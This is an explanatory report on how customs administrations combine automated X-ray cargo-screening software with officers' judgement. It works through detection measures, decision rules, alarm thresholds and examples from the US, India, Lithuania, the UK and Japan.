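# Combining automated X-ray image screening with officer decisions in customs inspection

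## How customs officers use X-ray images, and what the software adds

Customs administrations use X-ray scanners to look inside containers, vehicles, parcels and baggage without opening them, which is usually called non-intrusive inspection (NII). An officer examines the image and decides whether it looks suspicious. If it does, colleagues may search the item by hand. Software can now analyse the same images and flag some of them with an alarm, a box drawn around an area, or a risk score above a set threshold. An administration that buys such software has to decide how much weight to give a flag, when an officer may overrule it, and how to check afterwards whether the officer or the software was right.

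### One truck at a land border

*Land Port Inspections* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects vehicles at land crossings, in enough detail to follow a single truck through the process.

Before the truck reaches the port, and so before any X-ray image exists, CBP staff use the manifest (the carrier's list of what is on board), law-enforcement intelligence and the results of past inspections to pick out cargo they consider high-risk. In *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, her testimony to a House subcommittee as a senior CBP official, Sabatino (2026) names the Automated Targeting System as one of the tools for this.

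At the crossing, the truck drives through a portal on its way to the inspection booth. The portal sends low-energy X-rays through the cab, so the driver can stay seated, and X-rays of varying energy through the trailer. Drivers who object can take an opt-out lane. In the image review, an officer at a command centre checks the images for anything unusual and gives a verdict of "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The reviewer sends that verdict to the primary officer in the booth, who interviews the driver, checks the documents and looks for alerts on the traveller or the vehicle.

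If the reviewer wants a closer look, the primary officer refers the truck to secondary inspection. The primary officer can also refer a truck because of a strange answer or an alert in the system, even if its image looked fine.

In secondary inspection, officers first try to narrow down where the problem is. They may scan the truck again, walk a dog around it, hold a density meter against the door panels and tyres, or feed a videoscope into the fuel tank. If these checks point to something, they unload the cargo and, if necessary, remove or drill into parts of the vehicle. This physical search is the examination, and what officers find is the outcome. CBP then releases the truck or seizes what it found. In November 2025, according to Sabatino, officers at a bridge in Laredo, Texas, found nearly 2,000 pounds of methamphetamine in a truck hauling decorative items.

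The outcome for that truck is known. If the reviewer passes a truck and officers at the booth let it through, nobody searches it, so a wrong "not suspicious" decision goes undetected unless the contraband turns up somewhere else later.

Scanning has moved earlier in this sequence. CBP has used large scanners since 1996, but until 2020 it kept nearly all of those for road vehicles in secondary inspection, where officers scanned vehicles they already had some reason to suspect. A portal in front of the booth scans every vehicle in the lane. The images that reach the command centre now come mostly from ordinary traffic, which greatly changes the meaning of a suspicious image (see the worked numbers below).

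### What an X-ray image of cargo shows

Scanners produce two main kinds of image. A transmission scanner sends X-rays through the load to a detector on the far side. Steel and other dense materials show up clearly, but drugs and explosives may leave only a faint mark. A backscatter scanner detects the X-rays that bounce back towards the source. It shows low-density organic material such as drugs better, but it cannot penetrate anything thick. Many machines produce both images. According to CBP figures reprinted by GAO, low-energy systems penetrate about 4 inches of steel, medium-energy systems about 6, and high-energy systems about 11 to 13. People generally have to get out of the vehicle before a high-energy scan because of the radiation dose.

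A transmission X-ray image shows everything along the beam's path at the same spot, so a package in the middle of a trailer overlaps with the walls, the pallets and the goods in front of and behind it. In a trailer full of identical sacks, a foreign object may still show up as a break in the pattern, but a mixed load has no regular pattern to compare it with. Very dense cargo lets too little of the beam reach the detector, so that part of the image goes dark and gives the officer no evidence either way about what is there. A view from a second angle helps with overlap but much less with dense cargo.

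Software has the same difficulty. *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (2016) argued that programs should be expected to do worse on cargo than on baggage, because a container may hold anything that fits in it. *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using Deep Learning* (2016) made the same comparison. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the error rates in these papers are out of date, but the shadows and the variety of cargo have not changed.

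### What the software puts on the image

DHS's *Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work* (2023) lists what CBP wanted its software to do: detect specific items, anomalies in uniform and mixed loads, and modifications to the vehicle, and check the cargo against its tariff code. MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis* reports that a newer request, from April 2026, adds risk scores. Vendors often sell these functions together under one name, but they fail in different ways, so anyone running them needs to know which one produced a given flag.

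Object detection draws a box around something that resembles a known item, such as a pistol or a carton of cigarettes. Developers train it on many labelled images of that item, and it is weakest where such images are scarce. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) describes this problem for baggage and parcel scanners, but does not cover containers. Firearm parts rarely appear in real scans, so developers have few images to train on. The parts are also small, traffickers may split them across shipments, and newer ones made of carbon-infused polymer or aluminium look different on an X-ray because of their densities. The other typical error is flagging a harmless object that looks like the item. The programme also notes that outsiders have found vendors' claims hard to verify.

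Anomaly detection software instead learns what normal images look like and flags departures from them, so nobody has to supply examples of every drug or hiding place. It suits searches for false floors or altered fuel tanks. But many unusual things are legal, so the software can also flag a legitimate repair or a carelessly packed trailer. It may also miss contraband that a smuggler has packed to look like the rest of the load.

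A third type compares the image with the declaration. This is important in customs work because a false description can be a revenue offence even when the goods are legal. Pekassa Nsangou (2026), in *Scanner inspection of containers*, an article from Cameroon Customs, gives two examples from the port of Douala. In one, the importer had declared only the vehicles in a container that also held other goods. In the other, two containers declared as sawn timber, which was exempt from duty, held squared logs. Officers caught both discrepancies from the scanner images. Software that does this has to recognise types of cargo, which was hard a decade ago. *Detection of concealed cars* cites an earlier system that put only 51% of images in the right category. Even a perfect classifier would have limits, because different goods can look identical on an X-ray and a vague description matches almost anything.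 A correctly declared shipment of furniture would also still look like furniture if it had a kilogram of cocaine hidden inside. When the software does find a mismatch, the cause may be a clerical error.

Checking that containers are empty is the easiest of these tasks to automate and could save a lot of time. About 20% of cargo is declared as empty, according to *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016), a review of the field. A port could send those containers through a separate automated lane. One system in the review classified 97.2% of images correctly, and *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats* cites another that reached 99.2% after training only on images of empty containers. The important measure is the smallest object the software can detect. One experiment in the review shrank the images to 32 by 9 pixels, so each pixel would cover roughly 40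 by 30 centimetres of a 40-foot container. That is enough to detect a forgotten pallet, but not a packet taped inside a corner post.

Some software estimates quantities. In *The AI revolution is underway, and this is good news for Customs*, Chen (2022) wrote that it can count the items in a consignment and work out their size and weight within seconds. He showed an image that the software had marked as containing 5.2 litres of bottled wine. Chen chairs the scanner manufacturer NUCTECH, and his article gives no margin of error. Weight estimates from X-rays depend on how much of the beam the goods absorb, so they should be least reliable for dense loads that let little of the beam through. They also cannot reveal that goods have been swapped for others of the same weight.

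Last, a risk score reduces one or more of these outputs, sometimes together with data about the shipment, to a single number. This is convenient for sorting a queue, but an officer who sees an 80 cannot tell from the score whether the software found a gun shape or an odd floor. An 80 also does not mean an 80% chance of contraband unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes.

### More scans than readers

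Administrations want this software mainly because they have so many images to analyse. According to Sabatino, CBP carried out over 17 million large-scale scans with 405 systems in the 2025 fiscal year, and 38 more systems were due by the end of September 2026. In its 2026 request, quoted in Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026), the agency called the volume of data potentially "overwhelming for human operators". In *Increasing automated detection capabilities at the UK border*, the UK's Border Force similarly describes manual analysis as time-consuming and prone to error.

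CBP still scans a modest share of traffic, but the share is rising fast. GAO found that at the southwest border, CBP scanned 2% of passenger vehicles and 16% of commercial vehicles in fiscal 2020, and 8% and 27% in fiscal 2024. Sabatino told the subcommittee that the figures had reached 13% and 37% by January 2026, according to FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away*. The target for the southwest border was 40% of passenger vehicles and 70% of commercial vehicles by the end of September 2026. This target follows a 2021 law that required CBP to plan for scanning every car, truck and rail container at land ports by 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* reports that CBP scanned about 98% of rail cars and 2% of sea containers in fiscal 2024.

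Staffing for image review has not kept up with the scanners. GAO's auditors visited all four field offices that had portals in front of the booths, and officials at each said they did not always have enough people to use the machines fully. At one port, some of the truck portals were idle during the visit, and officers said the extra image reviewers had never arrived. Breakdowns also kept scanners out of use, a problem image software does not address. Benedict repeated the staffing finding to Congress in January 2026 (*Border Security*).

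If an officer needs two minutes per image, which is an assumption and not a CBP figure, reading 17 million images takes about 570,000 hours, or a little over 300 full-time posts at 1,800 hours a year. That total looks manageable for CBP's field operations office, which has nearly 34,000 people. Staffing individual portals is probably harder, because each one needs a reader whenever its lane is open, including at night and at the busiest hour. This would explain CBP's interest in regional command centres, where one pool of officers could read images for many crossings. Scanning all of the roughly 115 million cars, trucks and rail containers that entered through land ports in fiscal 2024 would require more than 2,100 posts at the same two minutes each. CBP's scanning plan, as GAO reports it, relies on new technology to reach 100% without a large number of additional officers.

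The seaport of Douala scans nearly all its containers. Cameroon began with one mobile scanner for high-risk containers, decided in October 2016 to scan systematically, and now runs four fixed scanners that can each process up to 100 containers an hour. At full speed, they produce 400 images an hour for officers to compare with manifests and declarations, and the port has added software that detects anomalies and cross-checks images against the declaration. Tank containers, open-top containers and outsized loads cannot go through the scanners and usually get a physical inspection instead. Pekassa Nsangou writes that in 2025 scanner images led to almost 90% of the corrected declarations in one customs sector. This figure doesn't measure how many errors customs missed, and since officers have an image for nearly every container, one would expect images to feature in most corrections.

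CBP's 2023 statement of work described a goal of having software analyse images of low-risk traffic on its own and help officers with the rest. The 2026 request refers to keeping a human in the loop. In May 2026 a CBP official said that the agency was building AI models into its inspection systems to flag suspected contraband for officer review, according to MeriTalk's *CBP Expands AI, Biometric Technology Ahead of FIFA World Cup, Olympics*. Flags save reading time only if officers spend less time on unflagged images, and whether that is safe depends on the software's error rates.

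### Measuring a reader

Chen's article reports a contest in which software had higher "positive detection rates" than human operators, except for experts with more than ten years' experience, who did slightly better than the software. This result is impossible to interpret without the number of false alarms, because a program that flagged every scan would detect all the contraband. Overall accuracy is no better a measure, because if 2 scans in 1,000 contain contraband, a program that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time.

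A few measures avoid these problems, and a hypothetical port illustrates them. The port scans 100,000 items a year, of which 200 contain contraband. The table shows the results if officers read every image without software, and if the software's flags were used alone.

| Measure | Meaning | Officer alone | Software alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Share of scanned items that contain contraband | 0.2% | 0.2% |
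| Sensitivity | Share of items with contraband marked suspicious | 60% | 70% |
| Finds | Items with contraband marked suspicious | 120 | 140 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of clean items marked suspicious | 3% | 5% |
| False alarms | Clean items marked suspicious | 2,994 | 4,990 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of marked items that do contain contraband | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| d′ | How well the reader separates contraband from clean images | 2.13 | 2.17 |
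| Criterion | How reluctant the reader is to say "suspicious" | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The PPV, which customs reports often call the hit rate, is low for both. Of the 3,114 images the officers mark, 120 are right. There are 499 clean items for every one with contraband, so even a 3% error rate on the clean ones produces far more false alarms than finds, and the low PPV does not mean that the officers read badly. If the same officers read a stream in which 2% of the items contained contraband, perhaps because they were selected using good intelligence, their PPV would rise to 29% with no change in skill. A port that moves its scanners from secondary inspection to the front of the booth should therefore expect its hit rate to fall. Comparing hit rates between two ports, or between two years, is risky for the same reason. Real ports have the further problem of not knowing their base rate.

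The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. Suppose each image leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion. Images with contraband leave more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. Then d′ (say "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and the criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reader starts to say "suspicious". Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The formulas are:

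d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the officers, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.03) is −1.88, which gives a d′ of 2.13 and a criterion of 0.81. A criterion of zero would mean that the reader's miss rate on contraband equals the false-alarm rate on clean items. A positive criterion means that the reader is reluctant to flag items, which is sensible when nearly everything is clean.

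On these numbers, the software finds 20 more items than the officers but raises 1,996 more false alarms, or about 100 for each extra find. The two values of d′ are almost the same, so the software is hardly any better at telling contraband from clean cargo. It finds more mostly because it flags images on weaker evidence. If the officers relaxed their criterion until they too had a 5% false-alarm rate, the model predicts that they would find about 138 of the 200 items, against the software's 140.

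The table doesn't show whether the officers and the software find the same items. The officers' 120 could all be among the software's 140, in which case the officers find nothing the software misses. The overlap could also be as small as 60, and the two would then find all 200 between them.

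## Choosing how software flags and officer judgement are combined

An administration that has both an officer's verdict and a software flag for the same scan needs a rule for when to search. At the example port, officers find 120 of the 200 items with contraband, and the software finds 140. How many of the 200 the port catches depends on the rule and on how many items both the officers and the software find.

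### The "either" and "both" rules

Under the "either" rule, the port searches an item if the officer or the software marks it as suspicious. Under the "both" rule, it searches only items that both mark.

Suppose for now that their errors are independent. This means that officers spot the same share of the contraband that the software flags as of the contraband that it misses, and likewise for false alarms on clean items. If the officers mark a share p of a group of items and the software marks a share q, then:

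both = p × q

either = p + q − p × q

The subtraction avoids double-counting items that both the software and the officer mark. For contraband, p and q are the two sensitivities, so the "either" rule finds 0.60 + 0.70 − 0.42 = 88% of it (176 items) and the "both" rule finds 42% (84 items). For clean items, p and q are the false-alarm rates, which give about 7,830 false alarms under "either" and about 150 under "both".

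| Who marks the item | Contraband | Clean | Share with contraband | Contraband if both find 104 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer and software | 84 | 150 | 36% | 104 |
| Officer only | 36 | 2,844 | 1.3% | 16 |
| Software only | 56 | 4,840 | 1.1% | 36 |
| Neither | 24 | 91,966 | 0.03% | 44 |

When only the software or only the officer marks an item, it contains contraband about once in 80 or 90 cases, but when both mark it, the rate is more than a third. For comparison, the trade magazine FBJ reports that UK freight searches succeed 7% of the time on average.

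The "either" rule sends about 8,000 items a year to be searched, or 22 a day. Japan Customs says it takes around two hours to bring out and inspect all the cargo in one container, so a container port would need about 16,000 hours a year for these searches. The "both" rule leads to fewer than five searches a week, but officers using it would find 36 fewer items than they would without software.

### When both miss the same things

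It is optimistic to assume that the officer and the software detect objects independently, because they look at the same image. Dense cargo hides objects from both, and both tend to miss the same small objects and catch the same large, obvious ones.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the officers and the software have 104 finds in common instead of 84. Each performs as well as before, but "either" now finds 120 + 140 − 104 = 156 items, 20 fewer. Adding the two totals and subtracting the overlap works whether or not the errors are independent. The officers would now miss only 36 of the software's 140 finds.

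That is a small gain for the extra searches. The d′ model from the previous section predicts that officers working without software would find about 153 items if they relaxed their criterion until they raised the same 7,830 false alarms. The "either" rule finds 23 more items than that if errors are independent, but only 3 more with the larger overlap. In the second case, the port could have had nearly the same result by telling its officers to flag images on weaker evidence.

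Shared false alarms mainly damage the "both" rule. Suppose the software also flags 998 of the officers' false alarms, a third of the total, perhaps because both flag legitimate trailer repairs. Even with 104 finds, the PPV under "both" is 9%, far below the 36% in the table.

An administration has some control over this overlap. Software trained mostly on past seizures learns from contraband that officers already know how to find, which probably increases the overlap. Information from outside the image should reduce it. FBJ describes a three-person team that uses risk analysis to pick out about 70 suspicious companies a month. Searches based on its work find illegal goods 30–40% of the time. Such a team can correctly flag a container whose image shows nothing suspicious. Given two programs with the same error rates, a port should generally prefer the one that finds what its officers miss.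 Vendors can't supply a figure for the overlap, because it depends on the port's officers.

### From rules to working arrangements

Administrations usually decide when officers see the flags, which images officers read, and who can send an item to be searched, rather than writing down an "either" or a "both" rule. The table below gives results for the arrangements that can be calculated directly, again assuming that software and officer errors are independent.

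| Arrangement | Image readings by officers | Finds | False alarms | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers alone | 100,000 | 120 | 2,994 | 3.9% |
| Software clears low-scoring images, officers read the rest | 30,130 | 114 | 898 | 11% |
| Software refers every flagged item, officers read nothing | 0 | 140 | 4,990 | 2.7% |
| Software refers only the highest scores, officers read the rest | 99,864 | 134 | 3,091 | 4.2% |
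| Second officer settles every disagreement | 107,777 | 139 | 380 | 27% |
| Second officer reads flagged images that the first officer passed | 104,896 | 154 | 3,139 | 4.7% |

Three other arrangements (showing the flag during the review, asking the officer to decide first, and sorting the queue) do not have their own rows because their results depend on how officers behave or how much time they have.

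### Showing the flag during the review

In the simplest arrangement to introduce, the officer sees the software's boxes or scores next to the image and gives one verdict. *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes this arrangement at Indian Customs, where officers analyse the image using their own expertise while receiving the models' results, then decide whether it is "suspicious" or "not suspicious".

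India began developing the software at its National Customs Targeting Centre in 2022 and built it in-house from open-source models. One model proposes a tariff classification for the goods in the image. Another checks whether the load looks as uniform as the declared goods should, a third locates specific objects, and a fourth predicts weight to show possible discrepancies. The finds listed by Utpat and colleagues fit this design: firecrackers declared as miscellaneous items, cosmetics among garments, and cigarettes in cargo declared as air fresheners.

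They also report a higher hit rate, which they define as the proportion of the models' predictions that lead to irregularities being found, but they give no figures. India scans only consignments that the targeting centre's risk criteria select, so a rise could reflect better selection or a stricter alarm threshold instead of better image software. The measure also covers only the models' predictions, so it can't show whether officers do better with the software than without it.

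At the example port, the result of showing officers the flags could fall almost anywhere between the "both" and "either" rules. If officers accept 30% of the flags on images they would otherwise have passed, whether those flags are right or wrong, that adds about 17 finds and 1,452 false alarms. If they also drop a quarter of their own suspicions when the software shows no flag, that removes 9 finds and 711 false alarms, leaving about 128 finds and 3,735 false alarms. Compared with officers alone, this is 8 more finds and 741 more false alarms. Officers who could tell correct flags from false ones would do much better. A later section covers how officers react to flags in practice.

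This arrangement needs no second pass or extra staff, and an officer can check a boxed area against the manifest straight away. Its main drawback is that once the officer has seen the flag, nobody can tell what the verdict would have been without it, so the port loses the most direct way to measure the overlap on its own traffic.

### Asking the officer to decide first

The port can keep the officer's first verdict independent of the software by hiding the flag until the officer has recorded that verdict. The software then shows its result, and the officer can reconsider.

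The extra work is modest. At the example port, the software flags 5,130 images, and the officers have already called 234 of them suspicious. A second look at the remaining 4,896, at one minute each, takes about 80 hours a year, compared with more than 3,300 hours for the first reading at two minutes an image.

A port using this arrangement has to decide whether officers may withdraw a suspicion because the software found nothing. Allowing this puts at risk the 36 items that only officers had found, while forbidding it keeps those finds along with 2,844 searches of clean items. When drugs or weapons are at stake, forbidding it seems better, at least until the port knows how often the software misses what its officers see.

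The harder problem is that the same officer looks twice. An officer who has just passed an image may defend that verdict, or may miss the object again for the same reason. Flags may also appear too late to help the officer at the booth, because trucks arrive there soon after driving through the portal. India shows the results during the reading, and the Lithuanian, British and Japanese designs described below run the software first, so none of the four records an unaided verdict for every image. A port could still have officers decide first on a random share of its images and show the flags immediately on the others. It could then estimate the overlap without slowing the whole operation.

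### Sorting the queue

Software can also leave every decision to officers and change only the order in which they review X-ray images. The WTO case study *Smarter Screening* describes how Lithuanian Customs does this with DIRVA, a system it built with the IT company Novian.

Lithuania has around 1,000 images a day to analyse when all its border posts are open. A train can carry about 60 wagons, and analysts at headquarters have up to 30 minutes for all of them, or half a minute per wagon. DIRVA first checks whether each image is usable, then identifies the type of vehicle, reads the wagon number and matches it to the customs declaration. It then gives the wagon a risk score, draws a box around any suspected undeclared item, and ranks the wagons so that analysts can start with the riskiest. An analyst always decides whether to rescan or search.

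Analysts used to match wagons to declarations by hand, and a mistake could send officers to search the wrong wagon. Automating this may help as much as the anomaly detection, since it gives analysts more time to read images. The WTO gives no detection rates for the system, which cost about €2.2 million including tax, warranty and maintenance.

If officers eventually read every image with the same care, sorting may help them find contraband sooner but doesn't change how much they find. When they don't have time to read every image, sorting can help them find much more. Suppose officers at the example port can read only 30% of the images. If they read them in order of arrival, they would see about 60 of the 200 items with contraband and find 36. Under the signal detection model, with the software's d′ of 2.17, the top-scoring 30% of images would include about 95% of the items with contraband.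 If officers read those images first, they would see about 190 of these items and find 114.

If officers read only the top 30% of a sorted queue, the software has in effect cleared the other 70% of the images. A port that sorts its queue should therefore record how far down it officers get each day. Otherwise the cut-off moves with staffing and traffic without anyone having decided that it should, and the software may clear images on a busy night that an officer would have read on a quiet one.

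### Letting the software clear images alone

The UK has considered making such clearance official. Hart (2025), who directs Border Force's SCAN AI programme, set out a sequence of stages in *Strategies for the use of Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence in Border Processes*. First, specialist analysts working over a network replace officers who read scans at their own port. Software then helps those analysts by pointing out risks. After that, it also makes "high-certainty dismissal decisions autonomously", which would allow mass screening. In the last stage, its risk thresholds adjust to the number of examinations each port can carry out (see the next section). The stated aim is more seizures of higher-threat concealments at a lower staff cost.

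Every slide is marked "draft, not government policy". The slides present part of the sequence as planned, subject to funding, and the rest as possible future work that needs more money. They are therefore evidence of what the programme wanted in September 2025, not of what any port does.

Nwachukwu (2023), in *Operational challenges with Automated Detection*, called Border Force's hit rate "very low" and set out a route from networked scanners to full automation of maritime freight scanning, which he said could change the officer's role. *Increasing automated detection capabilities at the UK border* reports that staff at several ports later took part in trials of an anomaly detection system, and that this work was to support a business case for wider use. According to *How Border Force explored AI for freight scanning in just 12 weeks*, an account by the supplier Zaizi, the project put AI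 tools in front of officers for the first time. Neither Zaizi's account nor the report on the port trials gives error rates.

In the sorted queue, the software clears 70% of the clean images (69,860) and 5% of the contraband (10 items). Officers read the remaining 30,130 images, which cuts their reading by about 70%. At 60% sensitivity they find 114 of the 190 items left, 6 fewer than before, and their false alarms fall from 2,994 to 898. The sorted queue is the "both" rule with a much lower threshold for the software, since the port searches an item only if the software does not clear it and the officer then finds it suspicious.

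To get back to 120 finds, the officers must reach a sensitivity of 120 ÷ 190 = 63.2% on the images they still read. This looks achievable. In the same total hours, they could spend more than six minutes on each image instead of two. They could also relax their criterion slightly, which under the signal detection model would result in about 1,080 false alarms, still far fewer than before. However, the software probably clears the easy images, so the remaining ones will be harder on average than what the officers were used to.

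Shared errors help when software is used to clear images. If the officers would have missed all 10 of the cleared items anyway, the port still finds 120, but if they would have found all 10, it finds 110. Software that makes the same mistakes as the officers is therefore relatively safe for clearing images but adds little as a second opinion, so the best program for raising flags may not be the best one for clearing images.

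Repeated misses are a more serious risk than the average loss of 6 items. Software that clears a certain kind of load will tend to clear it every time, so a smuggling group that discovers this can keep using the same method, whereas an officer who misses a packet today may catch a similar one tomorrow. Under Hart's plan, officers would "audit and augment" the tools remotely, but auditing a random sample of cleared images would reveal very little missed contraband, because only about 1 cleared image in 7,000 contains any. If officers at the example port reread 2% of the cleared images, or about 1,400 a year, they would expect to catch one missed item roughly every eight years. An audit can still pick up unreadable images or cargo types that the software handles badly. To learn how much contraband the software clears, the port needs test items or other methods, which a later section covers.

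Autonomous clearance therefore makes most sense for narrow categories that the port can test thoroughly, such as containers declared empty. The case is weaker for mixed loads, and weaker still if the port plans to cut officer posts, because the break-even calculation relies on officers using some of the time saved to read the remaining images better.

### Letting the software refer items alone

In the opposite arrangement, flagged items go straight to a search without an officer reading their images. If the example port did this for every flag and stopped reading images altogether, it would get the software-alone results from the previous section. Nobody would rule out harmless lookalikes before the search or look at the unflagged images, including those of the 60 items that the software misses.

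A more cautious version reserves automatic referral for the highest scores and has officers read everything else. If the port sets the threshold so that only 1 clean item in 1,000 exceeds it, the signal detection model predicts that the software alone would refer about 36 items with contraband. Officers would have found most of these anyway, so total finds rise from 120 to 134, with 97 extra false alarms, or about 7 for each extra find. This looks like a good exchange, but the estimate depends on the distribution of the highest scores, where the bell-curve assumption is least reliable.

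Automatic referral suits parcels better than containers, because parcels take far less work to open and arrive in much larger numbers. S&T Office Tokyo's *Japan Customs taps AI for anti-smuggling enforcement* cites a press report in which Japan's Finance Ministry says an officer takes about 10 seconds to judge an X-ray image of a package. The six sites due to get the software first handled about 100 million international parcels a year, so reading one image of each would take nearly 280,000 hours.

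Japan has run such software on international mail for several years. The science agency JST reported in 2022 that NEC would supply it to the Tokyo office that clears foreign mail, starting that April. The software was to analyse images in real time as parcels passed through the scanner and do the primary screening, with routine monitoring of its accuracy in case the contents of the mail changed. Japan Customs' goal, according to its 2025 progress chart *スマート税関の実現に向けた取組状況（工程表）*, is for the AI to identify the contents and automatically select which mail to inspect.

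Its present role seems more modest. The English version of Japan Customs' 2025 report on smuggling lists the system under support for examining X-ray images, and in the Japanese version Japan Customs writes that it uses the AI "in part". The press report had described a plan to extend the system to all nine regional customs offices and their 68 branches, so the expansion was apparently incomplete. The system still appears to be in service. In *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026), the Fukuoka office of Japan's Ministry of Finance sought replacement network devices for an inspection assistant system for international mail.

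Japan Customs' newest plan, *税関中長期構想 2030* (2026), sets out its strategy to 2030 and describes AI as support for officers' judgements and decisions. It would link the analysis of mail X-rays to risk analysis of the sender's customs data, adding outside information that makes shared errors less likely. For small air cargo, it envisages X-raying every consignment and using AI to examine the images together with the declarations. The plan responds to a growing workload, as Japan cleared about 230 million import declarations in 2025, nearly five times as many as in 2019. None of these documents gives the mail system's sensitivity or false-alarm rate, so they don't show whether automatic selection would be safe.

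### Sending disagreements to a second reader

The last arrangement uses extra officer time only where the first officer and the software disagree. A second officer reads those images and makes the final decision. At the example port, there are 7,777 such images, of which 92 contain contraband. If the second officer is as good as the first and makes independent errors, the port finds the 84 items that the first officer and the software both flagged, plus 60% of the 92, for a total of 139. False alarms fall to about 380.

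This option appears to offer the best trade-off in the table, but only if the second officer achieves 60% sensitivity and a 3% false-alarm rate, which is hardly realistic when reading only difficult images. At those rates, the port spends about 260 hours on extra reading, finds 19 more items than officers alone and avoids some 2,600 useless searches. With a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 30% on those images, the port ends up with about 121 finds and 2,455 false alarms, only slightly better than having no software.

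Letting the second officer cancel the first officer's suspicion also creates a policy problem, because the port will sometimes release a truck that a trained officer wanted to search. A narrower version avoids this by letting every "suspicious" verdict from the first officer stand and sending the second officer only the flagged images that the first one passed. This requires 4,896 extra readings, or about 160 hours. With the optimistic error rates, the number of items found rises to 154, with only 145 more false alarms. Even with the pessimistic rates, the port finds about 142 items, but it raises about 1,450 extra false alarms.

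The narrow version seems the best starting point for a port that can afford a second reader, because it can only add to what the officers already find. It also fits the move towards regional command centres, where a second officer is already available. The port should hide the first verdict from the second officer and mix in some unflagged images, since an officer who knows that every image was flagged has a reason to defer to the software. Once the port has enough search results, it could train a model to decide for each image whether to follow the officer or the software, but until then it cannot reliably tell which to trust on a given kind of load.

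## Setting the alarm threshold and selecting the algorithms to run

The software at the example port flags 5% of clean items because of where its alarm threshold is set. Such software usually gives each scan a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers a flag. A lower threshold catches more contraband but sends more clean cargo to be searched. The table shows six threshold settings for the same software, with finds calculated from the signal detection model. For simplicity, it assumes that the port searches all flagged items and no others.

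| False-alarm rate | Finds (of 200) | False alarms | PPV | Extra false alarms per extra find | Finds if the port can do only 2,000 searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 36 | 100 | 26% | 3 | 36 |
| 0.5% | 68 | 499 | 12% | 12 | 68 |
| 1% | 88 | 998 | 8.1% | 26 | 88 |
| 2% | 109 | 1,996 | 5.2% | 46 | 104 |
| 5% | 140 | 4,990 | 2.7% | 97 | 55 |
| 10% | 163 | 9,980 | 1.6% | 220 | 32 |

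As the alarm threshold falls, each additional find requires more needless searches. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% leads to about 12 needless searches for each additional find, and raising it from 5% to 10% leads to about 220.

### Weighing a search against a find

Suppose a search costs C, a find is worth B, and an item has a probability p of containing contraband. The port pays C whether or not officers find anything, so:

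expected gain from a search = p × B − C

The port should therefore refer an item when p is greater than C ÷ B. The cost, C, should include the trader's delay as well as the officers' hours, and the benefit, B, should include the harm prevented and any duty recovered. If a search costs $500 and a find is worth $50,000 (both invented figures), the port should search any item with more than a 1% chance of containing contraband.

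At the 5% setting, the PPV is 2.7%, which seems to pass this test easily. But PPV is an average over all flagged items, including those with very high scores, and the rule has to hold for the weakest item the port flags. The model can supply that item's probability. For a score s, measured in standard deviations above the average clean item:

odds of contraband at score s = base-rate odds × e^(d′ × s − d′² ÷ 2)

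A 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at s = 1.64, where the odds of a find are about 1 to 148. At that threshold, the port does 149 searches, costing $74,500, for each find worth $50,000. To bring the chance of a find at the threshold up to 1%, the port has to raise the threshold to s = 1.83, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 3.4%. It then makes 127 finds instead of 140 and raises 1,640 fewer false alarms.

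Young, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy*, put costs on the two kinds of error instead. Their formula for the expected cost per container is:

base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

In the paper's worked example, a miss costs 100,000 and a false alarm 500, so a search is worthwhile when the probability of contraband is above 500 ÷ 100,500, or about 0.5%. With those costs, the example port should accept a false-alarm rate of 6.6% and would make 149 finds. The paper's example also assumes a much lower base rate of 2 containers in 10,000. At that rate, the example port would have only 20 items with contraband among its 100,000 scans. The same costs would then lower the best false-alarm rate to 0.5%, and the port would find 7 of the 20. A port that starts scanning all its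 traffic instead of a suspicious selection should therefore expect to raise its threshold, even if the software hasn't changed.

Few administrations can say what a find is worth, but they can infer it from how they already choose searches. Running the software at a 5% false-alarm rate implies that one find justifies 149 searches. By the same calculation, the officers at the example port search as if one find justified about 89. If managers have no reason to hold the software and the officers to different standards, they could match the software to the officers' standard by setting its false-alarm rate to about 3%.

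The benefit of a search also varies with the goods. *GraphFC* (2023), a study of customs declarations rather than images, predicts both the probability of fraud and the revenue that an inspection would raise. A port could assess X-ray flags in the same way, which would require different thresholds for different kinds of flag. If a search costs $500, a suspected $5,000 duty fraud justifies it only when the probability of fraud is at least 10%. If stopping a suspected drug shipment is worth $50,000, a probability of 1% is enough.

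The cost in the rule depends on what happens after a flag. If an officer only has to look at the image again, the port can set a much lower threshold. At the 10% setting, spending one minute on each flagged image would take about 170 hours a year, the same as 85 two-hour container searches. The officers' patience limits how low the threshold can go, since about 60 flags would be wrong for each correct one. *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using Deep Learning* warned that unjustified alarms could lead operators to ignore the software (see the next section).

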